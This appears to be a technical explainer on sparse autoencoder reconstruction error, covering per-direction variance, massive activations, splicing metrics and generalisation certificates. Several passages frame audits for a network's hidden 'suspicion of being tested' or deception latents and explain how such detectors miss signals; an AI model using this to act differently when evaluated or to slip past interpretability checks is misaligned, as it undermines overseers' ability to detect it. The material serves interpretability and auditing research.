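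An edit to a network's activations can produce the expected output without showing which pathway the network normally uses. Lamsiyah and colleagues give an example with three numbers in which the output is the sum of the second and third. One input produces the activation (2, 0, 1) and an output of 1, and the other produces (0, 0, 0) and an output of 0. The first number differs between the inputs but doesn't affect the output. The second affects the output but is zero for both inputs, so the third produces the difference. A researcher then copies the first input's component along the direction (1, 1, 0) into the second input's activation. The result is (1, 1, 0), with an output of 1, as if the direction carried the information. But the edit used the difference in the first number to change the second, and left the third, which normally produces the difference in output, at zero.

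Transcoders have a related problem. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, trained one on a layer that takes absolute values, with one input repeated many times in the training data. The transcoder learned a component specifically for that input, though the layer had no such component.

### Why absence is harder to show than presence

A positive claim needs only one latent that passes its tests in the original network. Even if the reconstruction error is large, it stays in place during those tests, so the researcher measures how the network responds with all its information available. An absence claim covers the whole activation, but someone who reports that no latent for deception fired has searched only the latents, not the part of the activation that the SAE left out.

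Suppose the third number in the small example represents the network's suspicion that it is being tested. Only two of the four latents have directions that include this number, and both stay at zero for all four activations, while the number ranges from −1 to 1. An auditor who looked only at the latents would miss the signal every time, even though the SAE's explained variance is 0.91. The auditor could still correctly measure how the first latent affects an output, even if the reconstruction error were many times larger. The size of the error limits how strong a missed signal can be, but later layers may respond strongly to a weak signal.

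A perfect reconstruction would not settle the matter either, because of an effect called absorption. A dictionary may have a latent for "coding benchmark" that also carries the information that the prompt is a test. The general latent for tests then stays at zero on coding benchmarks, although nothing is missing from the reconstruction. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, traces absorption to the training objective. In an optimal dictionary, no latent is active only when another is, which rules out a "coding benchmark" latent that fires only alongside a general "test" latent. More broadly, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that no general theorem guarantees that an SAE recovers all of a network's features.

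A probe on the original activations avoids the SAE's errors, but a low score does not prove that a feature is absent either. Shi and colleagues consider two features stored in a single number, h = f1 − f2, where each feature is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The best linear probe explains only half the variance of each feature, however rare the features are. A nonlinear rule that assigns positive values of h to the first feature and negative values to the second is wrong only when both are present. If p is 0.01, this rule explains 99 percent of the variance.

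### Objections to the asymmetry

A positive claim can also be wrong, most obviously because its label is wrong. Devbunova's first probe would have supported a confident claim that the network recognised tests, and reconstruction error did not cause that mistake. Positive claims are therefore not safe, but the asymmetry remains because it concerns reconstruction error. A mistaken label is also easier to investigate, because the researcher has a particular latent and can write prompts designed to prove the label wrong. Peng and colleagues add that once an SAE has suggested a concept, researchers can mark the concept directly in their data and check the finding without the SAE. An unreliable latent therefore does less damage when it is used to suggest concepts than when it is used for detection, which depends on it firing.

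The objection is stronger against the full label claim. The claim "this latent responds to testing, not to something that accompanies testing" includes an absence claim, that no other explanation fits. Checks can rule out only the explanations someone has thought of, so a label can remain doubtful after passing many checks.

Reconstruction error can also create a false positive. In the small example, the activation (−2, 0, 0) has a dot product of 1.2 with d3 = (−0.6, 0, 0.8). This exceeds the threshold, so the latent fires and the reconstruction is (−0.72, 0, 0.96). If the third number represents suspicion, the reconstruction contains a lot of suspicion that is absent from the activation. Removing the latent's contribution would lower the activation's third number from 0 to −0.96, so an output that depends on that number would change and the latent would pass a simple causal test. Reading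 the third number from the original activation would reveal the mistake, so a claim that the concept was present on a particular text needs that reading as well as the intervention.

Claims of absence can be supported if they are narrow enough. An auditor might report that no linear probe on the activations of one layer separated tests from ordinary use with an AUROC above 0.55 on 1,000 matched prompts, and that the same method did find the signal in a copy of the network trained to recognise tests. The auditor has then specified the layer, the prompts, the kind of probe and how strong a signal the method could have missed. With only the SAE, the auditor can report that the latent stayed at zero, which is a fact about the SAE and leaves open whether the network represented the prompt as a test.

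## Measuring reconstruction error direction by direction

Explained variance can be high even when the reconstruction loses a whole direction, as in the small example, because the FVU is an average over directions weighted by how much the activations vary along each one. A direction gets this weight whether or not the network, or a claim about the network, depends on it.

### How large a loss the total can hide

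Let v be a direction of length 1 and e the reconstruction error. The FVU along v compares error and variance in that direction only:

FVU_v = mean of (v · e)² ÷ mean of (v · (x − x̄))²

Write f for the total FVU and s for the share of the total variance that lies along v. The squared error along v is part of the total squared error, so it cannot be larger. Dividing both by the total variance gives s × FVU_v ≤ f, and therefore

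FVU_v ≤ f ÷ s

If the total FVU is 20 percent and a direction carries 0.5 percent of the variance, the bound on that direction's FVU is 0.2 ÷ 0.005 = 40. This rules out almost nothing, since an FVU of 1 already means the direction is lost completely. Losing it would account for only 0.5 of the 20 percentage points of error. If the direction carries 40 percent of the variance instead, the bound is 0.2 ÷ 0.4 = 0.5, so the SAE must explain at least half of the variance along it. In general, any direction whose share of the variance is at or below the total FVU may be missing entirely from the reconstruction. In the small example, the third number's share is 0.625 ÷ 7.125, or 0.088, which equals the total FVU.

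*Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) points out that values can also exceed 1. This happens when an SAE adds something the activation lacks, as when the small SAE reconstructed the third number of (−2, 0, 0) as 0.96.

Few directions have a large enough share for the bound to cover them. The shares of perpendicular directions add up to 100 percent, so at most four can each have more than 20 percent. An activation in Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 perpendicular directions, so their average share is about 0.04 percent.

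Rare features are especially easy to miss because they contribute little to the total variance. A feature that adds a vector of length a to a fraction p of tokens contributes p(1 − p)a². If it appears on one token in 1,000, and its vector is as long as an activation's typical distance from the mean, it contributes about 0.1 percent of the total. A feature for suspicion of being tested could be this rare in ordinary text.

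The bound is a worst case, meant for readers who have only a published FVU. Anyone with access to the network and the SAE can calculate FVU_v directly.

### Massive activations

In many language models, one direction carries most of the variance because a few numbers in the activation vectors are enormous. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, called these numbers massive activations, using "activation" to mean a single number rather than the whole vector. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest is about 2,600, compared with a median of 0.2. In that model, they always appear at the same two positions in the vector, and only on the first token and the first full stop or line break.

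The values of these massive activations barely depend on the text. When Sun and colleagues set four of them to zero, the model's average accuracy on five tasks fell from 69 to 37 percent. When they replaced the four with their averages, accuracy did not change. The network therefore depends on these activations, but they carry little information about the text. They make later layers attend to the tokens where they occur, an effect known as an attention sink. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) traces them to a few early MLP blocks. They persist through the middle layers because the residual stream is a running total of the layers' outputs.

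Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) proved in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* that one very long vector makes a single direction dominate the total squared length. Suppose one of 100 vectors has length 100 and the other 99 have length 1. The long vector's squared length is 10,000 and the others' add up to 99, so the long vector's direction accounts for at least 99 percent of the total. The theorem uses lengths measured from zero, while variance is measured from the mean, but the result is nearly the same in this example.

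### Error outside the dominant direction

Delisle and Tan (2026) worked out the consequences for SAEs in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained TopK SAEs with 64 active latents per token on a middle layer of each of ten models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. In these models, the first principal component (PC1), the direction along which the activations vary most, accounted for between 70 and 99.9 percent of the variance.

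Delisle and Tan split each activation into its part along PC1 and everything perpendicular to it, which they call content. Squared errors in perpendicular parts add up, so

FVU_total = w1 × FVU_PC1 + (1 − w1) × FVU_content

where w1 is PC1's share of the variance. The SAEs rebuilt PC1 almost perfectly, and the error along it made up less than 0.3 percent of the total error. Leaving out that term gives

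FVU_content ≈ FVU_total ÷ (1 − w1)

This is the f ÷ s bound applied to all the content directions together. The SAEs nearly reach the bound because almost all their error is in the content. The table gives results on held-out text for nine of the models.

| Model | Variance along PC1 | Total FVU | Content FVU |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.44% | 14.1% |
| Pythia-70M | 81.9% | 2.04% | 11.3% |
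| Pythia-160M | 93.1% | 1.03% | 14.9% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 0.86% | 22.7% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 95.5% | 1.28% | 28.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 0.83% | 25.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.04% | 33.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% | 4.67% | 20.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 6.67% | 21.7% |

The Qwen SAEs have the best total FVU in the table, about 180 times lower than that of the Gemma-2-9B SAEs, but the worst content FVU.

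Calculating the Qwen figure from rounded numbers gives too high a value. The SAEs explain 99.96 percent of the variance and PC1 carries 99.9 percent, which would leave 0.0004 ÷ 0.001, or 40 percent, of the content outside PC1 unexplained. The more exact values, a total FVU of 0.000370 and a PC1 share of 99.888 percent, give 0.000370 ÷ 0.00112 = 0.330, in line with the measured 0.3298. When w1 is this close to 1, a small rounding error in either number changes the result a lot, so researchers should publish both with enough digits.

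The high total is accurate, and an SAE that rebuilds PC1 preserves something the network relies on to predict text. When Delisle and Tan replaced Qwen's PC1 component with its average, the model's prediction loss rose from 2.58 to 8.44. But most claims based on SAEs concern information about the text, and PC1 contains very little of it. Delisle and Tan also trained classifiers for sentiment, news topic and emotion on Qwen's activations. Average accuracy was 86.2 percent with the whole activation, 86.3 percent without PC1, and 38.7 percent with PC1 alone.

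Many public SAEs are less affected because their developers left out or rescaled the extreme tokens. For Gemma Scope, the content FVU is typically about 1.05 times the total FVU, though the ratio reaches 1.56 at layer 21 of Gemma 2 9B. For Gemma Scope 2, the median ratio is 2.1.

One layer 18 SAE from Qwen Scope, a public set of SAEs for Qwen models, had a total FVU of 0.23 and a content FVU of 20.8 when evaluated on all tokens, including those that its training left out. Without the 0.8 percent of tokens that had extreme activations, the total was 0.33 and the content FVU was 0.34. The SAE handled those extreme tokens very badly, but including them lowered the total FVU because they also added an enormous amount of variance.

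### Why the most important latents changed between training runs

Researchers often rank the importance of latents by setting one at a time to zero in the reconstruction and measuring how much worse the network becomes at predicting the next token. In seven of their ten models, Delisle and Tan found that latents the network depends on heavily did not appear in every SAE trained on it, contrary to what might be expected.

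They trained each SAE several times from different random starting weights. They counted a latent as shared if its direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with that of a latent in another run. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 most important latents were not shared, compared with about 27 of 50 latents chosen at random. In Qwen-2.5-7B and the three larger Pythia models, more than 43 of the top 50 were not shared. In the two Gemma models, where PC1 is weakest, 87 and 92 percent of the top 50 were shared.

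This happens because an SAE can build one direction out of many different sets of latents. Suppose an activation is (12, 0, 0), where the first number lies along PC1. One run might learn the directions (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0.6, −0.8, 0). With a value of 10 each, they add up to (12, 0, 0), because their second numbers cancel. Another run might learn (0.6, 0, 0.8) and (0.6, 0, −0.8), which also add up to (12, 0, 0) with values of 10. Both reconstructions are perfect, but the cosine similarity between any latent in the first pair and any in the second is only 0.36, so the latents don't match across runs.

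The same example shows why such latents look important. If a researcher sets the first latent of the first pair to zero, the reconstruction becomes (6, −8, 0). This removes half of PC1 and introduces −8 where the original activation had 0. Much of the damage could come from that −8. Delisle and Tan tested this by removing only the parts of the top 50 latents that were perpendicular to PC1, again one latent at a time. In four models this caused 88 to 100 percent of the damage, although the reconstruction of PC1 was unchanged.

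The paper calls the latents that together reconstruct PC1 "tiles". Each model had 38 to 106 tiles, about 1 percent of the latents in use. At most 2.6 percent of the tiles had a match in another run.

TopK training permits tiles because it limits the number of active latents but not their values. A single latent along PC1 could rebuild (12, 0, 0) with a value of 12, whereas the pair needs values adding up to 20. A penalty on the sum of the values, as in an L1 SAE, therefore favours the single latent. When Delisle and Tan added such a penalty for GPT-2, the proportion of the top 50 latents shared between runs rose from 6 to 95 percent, while sparsity and reconstruction error changed by less than 1 percent. But 73 percent of the top 50 still pointed partly along PC1, so many of the shared latents were still helping to rebuild it.

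Some of the instability comes from setting latents to zero. In another test, Delisle and Tan replaced a latent's value with other values it takes when active. For GPT-2, 83 percent of the top 50 were then shared, with no change to the SAE. For Pythia-1.4B the figure was only 27.5 percent, so the choice of ablation doesn't explain all of the instability.

When a ranking is full of tiles, researchers can wrongly conclude that an SAE has no latents for a concept. Delisle and Tan edited five latents from the top 50 to try to make a model switch between "is" and "are" when the subject of a sentence changed. In Pythia-1.4B, the edits never worked. After they excluded latents that pointed even slightly along PC1 from the ranking, editing five latents from the new top 50 worked in 32 percent of cases. Someone who tried only the original top 50 might have concluded that the SAE had no latents for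 grammatical number.

### Removing the dominant direction before training

Delisle and Tan's remedy is to keep PC1 away from the SAE. They subtract the PC1 component from each activation, train the SAE on what is left, and add the component back to the reconstruction:

reconstruction = SAE's output for the content + original PC1 component

In the models whose top latents had been unusually unstable, the shared part of the top 50 rose from 4–39.5 percent to 73–99.5 percent. The content FVU also fell, because the SAE no longer used latents for PC1. On tokens with massive activations, the ordinary SAEs for GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen had used about 63 of their 64 active latents for directions partly aligned with PC1.

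For Qwen, the content FVU fell from 33.0 to 21.8 percent. Almost all of this reduction remained when Delisle and Tan limited the SAE to 63 active latents to compensate for the extra PC1 value. In the other models, the content FVU fell by only 0.8 to 4.9 percent of its previous value. Removing PC1 therefore corrects the ranking in most affected models but leaves much of the content unexplained. It also has little effect on how many latents recur across the whole dictionary.

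Filtering the latents of an existing SAE improves their ranking without retraining. Excluding latents whose squared cosine similarity with PC1 is at least 0.01 removes 0.7 to 3.9 percent of the latents in use from the ranking, and 77.5 to 96 percent of the new top 50 are shared. The reconstruction and its error do not change.

Whitening, a broader alternative, rescales the activations so that every direction has the same variance. *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning* (2025) explains that this prevents training from favouring directions with high variance. The FVU of whitened activations is a plain average over perpendicular directions, so directions that had low variance count as much as the others. However, this also gives equal weight to directions that the network may not use. For Qwen, Delisle and Tan found that whitening reduced the content error by 39 percent, slightly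 more than removing PC1 did, but made the total error 2.4 times as large.

### Token position and kind of text

Massive activations occur on particular tokens, so the total FVU depends on which tokens a researcher includes. Delisle and Tan evaluated a public SAE for Pythia-160M on texts of different lengths. Its total FVU was 0.024 on texts of 128 tokens and about five times higher, 0.119, on texts of 2,049 tokens, because the extreme tokens near the start made up a smaller part of the longer texts. The content FVU fell slightly, from 0.19 to 0.18, so the SAE reconstructed the content slightly better on the longer texts.

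Leaving out the first token solves the problem for only some models. It reduces PC1's share of the variance from 97 to 3 percent in Llama-3.1-8B, but Qwen-2.5-7B still has 99.7 percent of its variance along PC1. Image networks have extreme tokens too. For DINOv2-B, *Beyond Semantics* (2026) reports an FVU of 0.001 on outlier tokens and 0.039 on all tokens.

Even with special tokens excluded, Lieberum and colleagues found that reconstruction error depends on a token's position. The error starts close to zero and rises steeply over the first few tokens, then keeps rising more slowly in the residual stream. An average over short prompts can therefore understate the error late in a long conversation.

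The kind of text also makes a difference. In *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025) trained an SAE for Qwen-2.5-7B on educational web pages and tested it on other material. They also tested a public SAE for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Text | Explained variance, Qwen SAE | Explained variance, Llama SAE |
|---|---|---|
| General web text | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| UN debates | 0.69 | 0.67 |
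| Chemistry | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Russian | 0.46 | 0.66 |

The Qwen SAE's unexplained share almost doubles from general text to Russian, but the Llama SAE's barely changes, so a result for one SAE does not reliably predict the result for another. An SAE could have captured much of the missing information. When Koriagin and colleagues trained a small second SAE on the first one's errors on Russian text, the two together explained 0.73 of the variance. Similarly, in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) found that SAEs trained only on medical questions explained 15 to 20 percent more of the variance than Gemma Scope SAEs did.

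Chat models are the most relevant case for many safety claims. Lieberum and colleagues applied SAEs trained on a base model to its chat version. The SAEs had only a small effect on the model's predictions, but the FVU was worse than that effect suggested. They conjecture that fine-tuning adds chat-specific features with little influence on the next token. If so, a claim about a chat model's behaviour may concern some features that the SAEs miss.

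### A procedure for reporting the error

A researcher who wants to use an SAE for a claim about a network can measure the error as follows.

1. Collect activations on prompts of the kind the claim concerns, with the same formatting and length. For a claim about suspicion of being tested, include both tests and ordinary requests. If every prompt is a test, the activations may hardly vary along the relevant direction, and the FVU along it becomes a ratio of two tiny numbers.
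2. Calculate the principal components and their shares of the variance. If one or a few dominate, remove them from both the activations and the errors, and report the remaining FVU next to the total and the shares. In Delisle and Tan's test on Pythia-160M, removing PC1 was enough to make the top latents reproducible, and removing up to 50 components brought little or no further gain.
3. Measure the FVU along the direction the claim is about, such as the direction of a probe trained on the original activations. Since probe directions depend on the wording of the prompts, as Noël found, repeat this for probes built from several wordings.
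4. Report the results separately for the first token, other special or extreme tokens, and ordinary tokens early and late in the text.
5. Report them separately for each kind of prompt, with the mean and variance calculated on that kind, and add general text for comparison.

Suppose an auditor follows these steps for a probe direction that separates tests from ordinary requests, and gets the following results.

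| Part of the activation | Variance | Mean squared error | FVU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | 1,000 | 21 | 2.1% |
| PC1 | 900 | 1 | 0.1% |
| Everything except PC1 | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| Probe direction, perpendicular to PC1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 80% |

The SAE explains 97.9 percent of the variance overall but only 20 percent along the direction that matters for the claim, so the auditor should not use its latents to argue that the network did not recognise the test.

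## Measuring how much of the network's behaviour survives

If the FVU along a direction is 80 percent, the SAE loses most of the information there, but later layers may not use that information. Researchers check this by splicing. They run the network on a text, replace the activation at one layer with the SAE's reconstruction, usually at every token, and run the remaining layers on the result. Then they compare the predictions with the original network's.

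### Comparing the predictions

At each token, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. There are three common ways to compare the original probabilities with the spliced ones:

- Rise in cross-entropy: cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the token that actually comes next, averaged over the text. The rise is the spliced loss minus the original loss.
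- KL divergence: this compares all the probabilities, not just the one for the actual next token. If p is the original probability of a token and q the spliced one, KL is the sum of p × log(p ÷ q) over all tokens.
- Top-token agreement: the share of positions at which both networks give the same token the highest probability.

Loss and KL are measured in nats when computed with natural logarithms and in bits when computed with base-2 logarithms. One nat is about 1.44 bits. The table compares the measures for a vocabulary of three tokens, A, B and C, when the next token in the text is A.

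| Original probabilities (A, B, C) | Spliced probabilities (A, B, C) | Rise in cross-entropy (nats) | KL (nats) | Same top token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.40, 0.10 | 0.50, 0.10, 0.40 | 0 | 0.416 | Yes |
| 0.46, 0.44, 0.10 | 0.44, 0.46, 0.10 | 0.044 | 0.001 | No |
| 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.80, 0.15, 0.05 | −0.288 | 0.105 | Yes |

Cross-entropy does not detect the exchange between B and C in the top row. In the middle row, the most likely token changes, although the probabilities barely change. In the bottom row, the loss falls, and over a whole text such falls can cancel rises elsewhere. KL is never negative, so its values cannot cancel each other. It is therefore the better default for claims about how closely the spliced network matches the original.

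### Loss recovered and equivalent compute

A rise in loss is hard to judge without something to compare it with. Many papers therefore report loss recovered, which *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) defines as

loss recovered = 1 − (spliced loss − original loss) ÷ (zero-ablation loss − original loss)

The zero-ablation loss is the network's loss when researchers replace the activation with a vector of zeros. A perfect SAE scores 100 percent, and one that always returns zeros scores 0 percent. The benchmark *SAEBench* (2025) uses the same scale, as does *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026).

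The zero-ablation baseline makes SAEs look better than they are. The residual stream carries everything the earlier layers have computed, so setting it to zero ruins the predictions, and even a poor reconstruction does much better. Gao and colleagues made this criticism in 2024 and proposed another measure, the compute needed to train a model to the same loss as the spliced network. By the zero-ablation measure, their SAE with 16 million latents recovered 98.2 percent of GPT-4's loss, but a model trained with only 10 percent of GPT-4's pretraining compute would match the spliced network's loss.

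A sparse autoencoder can recover a high percentage of the loss even if using its reconstruction raises the network's loss to that of one trained with much less compute. Suppose a network has a loss of 2.00 nats, which rises to 2.18 when the reconstruction replaces an activation and to 12.00 when zeros replace it. The loss recovered is 1 − 0.18 ÷ 10, or 98.2 percent. Loss falls slowly as training compute grows, so a similar network trained with a tenth of the compute might also have a loss of 2.18. The score also depends on the baseline. If replacing the activation with its mean instead of zeros gives a loss of 7.00, the loss recovered is 96.4 percent, so scores with different baselines are not comparable.

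Equivalent compute is easier to interpret, but calculating it requires loss curves for a family of models, and outsiders often don't have those curves. The research group EleutherAI didn't have them for Gemma 2 9B, so it could only guess at the equivalent compute. A spliced network may also have different abilities from a less-trained model with the same loss.

### Why equal errors can have unequal effects

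Let y be one of the network's outputs, such as the score it gives to a word that begins a refusal. Let g be the gradient of y, which lists how fast y changes with each number in the activation. Splicing subtracts the reconstruction error e from the activation, so for small errors

change in y ≈ −g · e

The small SAE from earlier reconstructs (3, 2, 0.5) as (3, 2, 0), with an error of (0, 0, 0.5). If g is (0.2, 0, 4), splicing lowers y by 2. An SAE that returned (2.5, 2, 0.5) would have an error of (0.5, 0, 0). The squared error would be the same, 0.25, but splicing would lower y by only 0.1.

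Errors of the same length can differ more in their effect on y as the number of dimensions grows. In a space of n dimensions, an error in a random direction typically has 1/√n times the effect of an equally long error along the gradient. For the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B, the ratio is 1/48.

KL is zero when there is no error and cannot go below zero, so it has no first-order term in the error. For small errors, it is about half the variance of the changes in the network's scores for the possible next tokens, with each token weighted by its original probability. Doubling a small error without changing its direction therefore roughly quadruples the KL. This approximation fails for larger errors. In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) scaled up SAE errors in GPT-2 small and found that KL typically stayed nearly flat at first and then rose more linearly.

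Comparisons between kinds of SAE confirm that squared error does not determine how much an SAE changes the network's predictions. Gao and colleagues found that TopK SAEs raised the loss less than other types at the same sparsity and squared error. End-to-end SAEs, trained to keep the KL low, can have large squared errors and still preserve the predictions well.

### Are SAE errors worse than random ones?

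In 2024 Wes Gurnee ran GPT-2 small on about 2 million tokens of text, replacing each activation in the residual stream with either its sparse autoencoder reconstruction or a random point at the same distance from the original. Depending on the layer, the reconstructions changed the network's predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points did, measured by KL divergence. The gap remained when he replaced the activation of only one token, so it did not come only from errors building up over many tokens. He called the errors pathological because they seemed to fall in directions that affected the network's output unusually strongly.

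Stefan Heimersheim and Jake Mendel argued in the same year that Gurnee's random errors were a poor comparison. Those errors were equally likely to point in any direction, whereas real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. Heimersheim and Mendel instead generated artificial activations with the same mean and covariance as real ones, and moved the original activation towards them.

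Lee and Heimersheim then found a flaw in that comparison. Moving an activation towards another one also shrinks the original, which has a large effect by itself. They instead used errors along the difference between two other activations, either artificial or real. At layer 6, these errors produced almost the same KL as SAE errors of the same length. The match was less consistent at other layers, and they did not explain why.

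*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) supports the reply with a different test, which moved an activation in steps towards a target and recorded the step at which the network's response changed fastest. On average, this was step 41.1 for real activations, 41.5 for their reconstructions and 52.5 for random ones. The network therefore responded to reconstructions almost as it did to real activations, with a small systematic shift.

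Lee and Heimersheim reproduced Gurnee's measurement, but the better comparison suggests that SAE errors look unusually harmful only because random errors are unusually harmless. The errors still matter to anyone who relies on an SAE. If activations are sums of features, the difference between two real activations is a mixture of features, so an SAE error does about as much damage as adding an arbitrary mixture of features of the same length. The evidence is mostly averages from one small network, although Gurnee found that some reconstructions were no worse than random points while others were much worse.

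### A certificate for the spliced network

Splicing results describe only the texts that researchers tested. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, derived a bound that extends to new texts from the same source with 95 percent confidence. It concerns the network's risk, meaning its expected loss on such texts:

network risk ≤ proxy risk + loss gap + Δ × share of texts with unseen latents

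To calculate the terms, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal run the SAE on 2.24 million tokens of calibration text and collect every latent that is among the 64 largest at any token. The proxy is the spliced network restricted to these latents. The loss gap is the average absolute difference between the loss of the original network and that of the spliced network with all latents available. On some new texts, the unrestricted spliced network uses a latent that the proxy lacks, and Δ is the most that the loss could change as a result.

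The proof has two steps. First, the network's loss on any text is at most the spliced loss plus the absolute difference between the two. Second, restricting the SAE to the calibration latents changes the spliced loss only if the text activates a latent outside that set, and then by at most Δ.

Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal average each predicted probability with that of a uniform guess. For Llama-3-8B, this keeps the loss between 1 and 17.97 bits, which makes Δ 16.97. A further margin allows for the limited number of test texts. It is 0.75 bits for 10,000 texts and shrinks to zero as the number grows, leaving what they call the asymptotic floor:

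layer 30: 6.206 + 0.915 + 16.969 × 0.0029 = 7.17 bits

layer 16: 10.722 + 5.448 + 16.969 × 0.0518 = 17.05 bits

A certificate counts as informative if it is below 16.97 bits, the loss of a model that gives every token the same probability. Layer 30 can meet this criterion, but layer 16 cannot, however many texts are tested. The table also gives results for the other layers and the spliced network's accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right continuation from four options. The original network scores 63.4 percent.

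| Layer | Loss gap (bits) | Floor (bits) | Top-token agreement | HellaSwag accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10.42 | 26.29 | 0.8% | 27.3% |
| 8 | 9.86 | 25.24 | 0.0% | 25.2% |
| 12 | 6.84 | 19.32 | 14.7% | 30.6% |
| 16 | 5.45 | 17.05 | 18.1% | 40.3% |
| 20 | 3.45 | 12.52 | 36.2% | 44.1% |
| 24 | 2.61 | 10.72 | 46.6% | 54.1% |
| 28 | 2.56 | 10.55 | 49.6% | 56.2% |
| 30 | 0.92 | 7.17 | 67.0% | 58.2% |

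The criterion is very weak. Layer 20 passes even though the spliced network picks the same top token as the original only 36 percent of the time. The proxy risk is roughly the network's own loss, 5.29 bits, plus the loss gap, so the floor counts the gap twice:

floor ≈ 5.29 + 2 × loss gap + term for unseen latents

Without unseen latents, any gap below about 5.8 bits would pass. With a gap that large, splicing would typically divide the probability of the correct token by about 57.

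Layer 16 fails by only 0.08 bits, and the term for unseen latents contributes 0.88 bits. The layer would pass if more calibration text reduced the share of texts with unseen latents from 5.2 to below 4.7 percent, even though its reconstructions would be no better. The loss gap and top-token agreement are therefore more useful than the pass/fail result.

The bound is also unnecessary for anyone who only wants to know the network's risk. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal acknowledge that measuring the original network's loss directly gives a tighter bound, about 5.5 bits with 10,000 texts. They aim to test whether the SAE preserves enough to support a bound calculated through it. The guarantee does not cover other kinds of text, and the certificates became uninformative on sequences of random tokens.

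### How later layers amplify an error

An error at an early layer passes through more of the network than one at a late layer. For small errors, each layer multiplies the incoming error by a matrix J, which contains the derivatives of the layer's output with respect to its input. After h layers,

error ≈ J_h × … × J_2 × J_1 × original error

If the error grew by 20 percent at each layer, it would be 1.4 times as large after two layers and 18 times as large after 16. Real errors grow in some directions and shrink in others, so an error's final size depends on its direction as well as the number of layers.

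To separate the quality of the reconstruction from the amplification of its errors by later layers, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal ran the original activation and its reconstruction through a limited number of layers and compared the predictions. For SAEs at layers 4 and 8 of Llama-3-8B, the difference was noticeable at the start and grew sharply within one or two layers, eventually reaching a KL divergence of more than 11 bits. Errors from layers 12 to 20 started smaller but accumulated, while those from layers 24 to 30 started small and hardly grew. The late SAEs therefore benefited from better reconstructions and less amplification, not just from being closer to the output.

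In GPT-2 small, by contrast, the certificates were similar at all six layers tested when calculated without an extra penalty for the choice of latents. Early layers are therefore not always harder to replace, and the Llama results may partly reflect how Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal used the SAEs.

### Did the common TopK rule cause the early failures?

To make the SAEs comparable, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal kept only each SAE's 64 largest latents at each token. The Llama SAEs had been trained with 192 active latents, so this discarded two thirds of them.

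At layer 30, a stricter version of the certificate needed fewer texts to become informative when there were more latents. It first became informative after about 774,000 texts with 16 latents, 61,000 with 32, 5,000 with 64 and 1,000 with 128. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal did not report this comparison for the early layers, so the effect of the rule there is unknown.

Other work suggests that discarding the weakest latents should not normally cause a collapse. Gao and colleagues found that a TopK SAE's reconstruction improves as latents are added, up to the number used in training. In Gemma 2 9B at layer 11, EleutherAI kept only the largest 20 percent of active latents and got a KL divergence of the same order of magnitude as when it kept them all. The same rule degraded Llama-3-8B by less than one bit at layer 30, so it could explain the failures in early layers only if its effect were much larger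 there.

Delisle and Tan trained an SAE with 64 active latents for the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, and splicing it in raised the loss by 0.089 nats, or 0.13 bits. The increase Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal measured at layer 16 of Llama-3-8B was about 40 times as large. The models, texts and loss calculations differ, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the rule, but it shows that an SAE limited to 64 active latents at a middle layer need not raise the loss that much.

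Massive activations could explain why the early layers did worst. In Llama-3.1-8B, Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction from the output of the MLP in layer 1, and the loss rose from 2.60 to 10.91 nats. At the middle layer, they replaced the component along that direction with its average, and the loss rose only to 4.61. An SAE that failed to rebuild this direction would therefore do more damage early in the network. Their SAE used 62 latents to rebuild it, almost exclusively on the first token. If the SAEs with 192 active latents used more than 64 of them to rebuild the direction, the common rule would have removed part of what the network needed.

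This explanation is untested. Repeating the early-layer runs with 192 latents would measure the effect of the rule, and leaving the first token's activation unchanged would measure the effect of massive activations at that token. Until someone runs both tests, the early floors apply to these SAEs with two thirds of their active latents removed, not to early layers in general.

### Different latents can preserve the same behaviour

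Splicing tests only the reconstruction. As the small example showed, different latent values can produce the same reconstruction, and they then get the same result on every splicing measure. A perfect result would therefore be no evidence that a particular set of latents matches the network's features.

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal found that the pairing of values and directions matters. When they gave each latent's value to another latent chosen at random, the loss gap grew substantially in all three networks they tested. But they point out that a dictionary of uninterpretable latents could be just as sensitive to this change. A good average result also provides little information about any particular weak latent, because EleutherAI could drop most active latents in Gemma without changing the order of magnitude of the KL.

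Preserved behaviour is weak evidence that an SAE has captured the network's mechanisms. When the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activations at one layer, the network's own later layers still do the rest of the computation, so the SAE does not have to explain how they work. Replacing activations at many layers at once is a harder test. Lee and Heimersheim note that end-to-end SAEs, which are trained to preserve the network's output, might do so by sending the computation along a different path. One version also penalises errors in later layers to discourage this.

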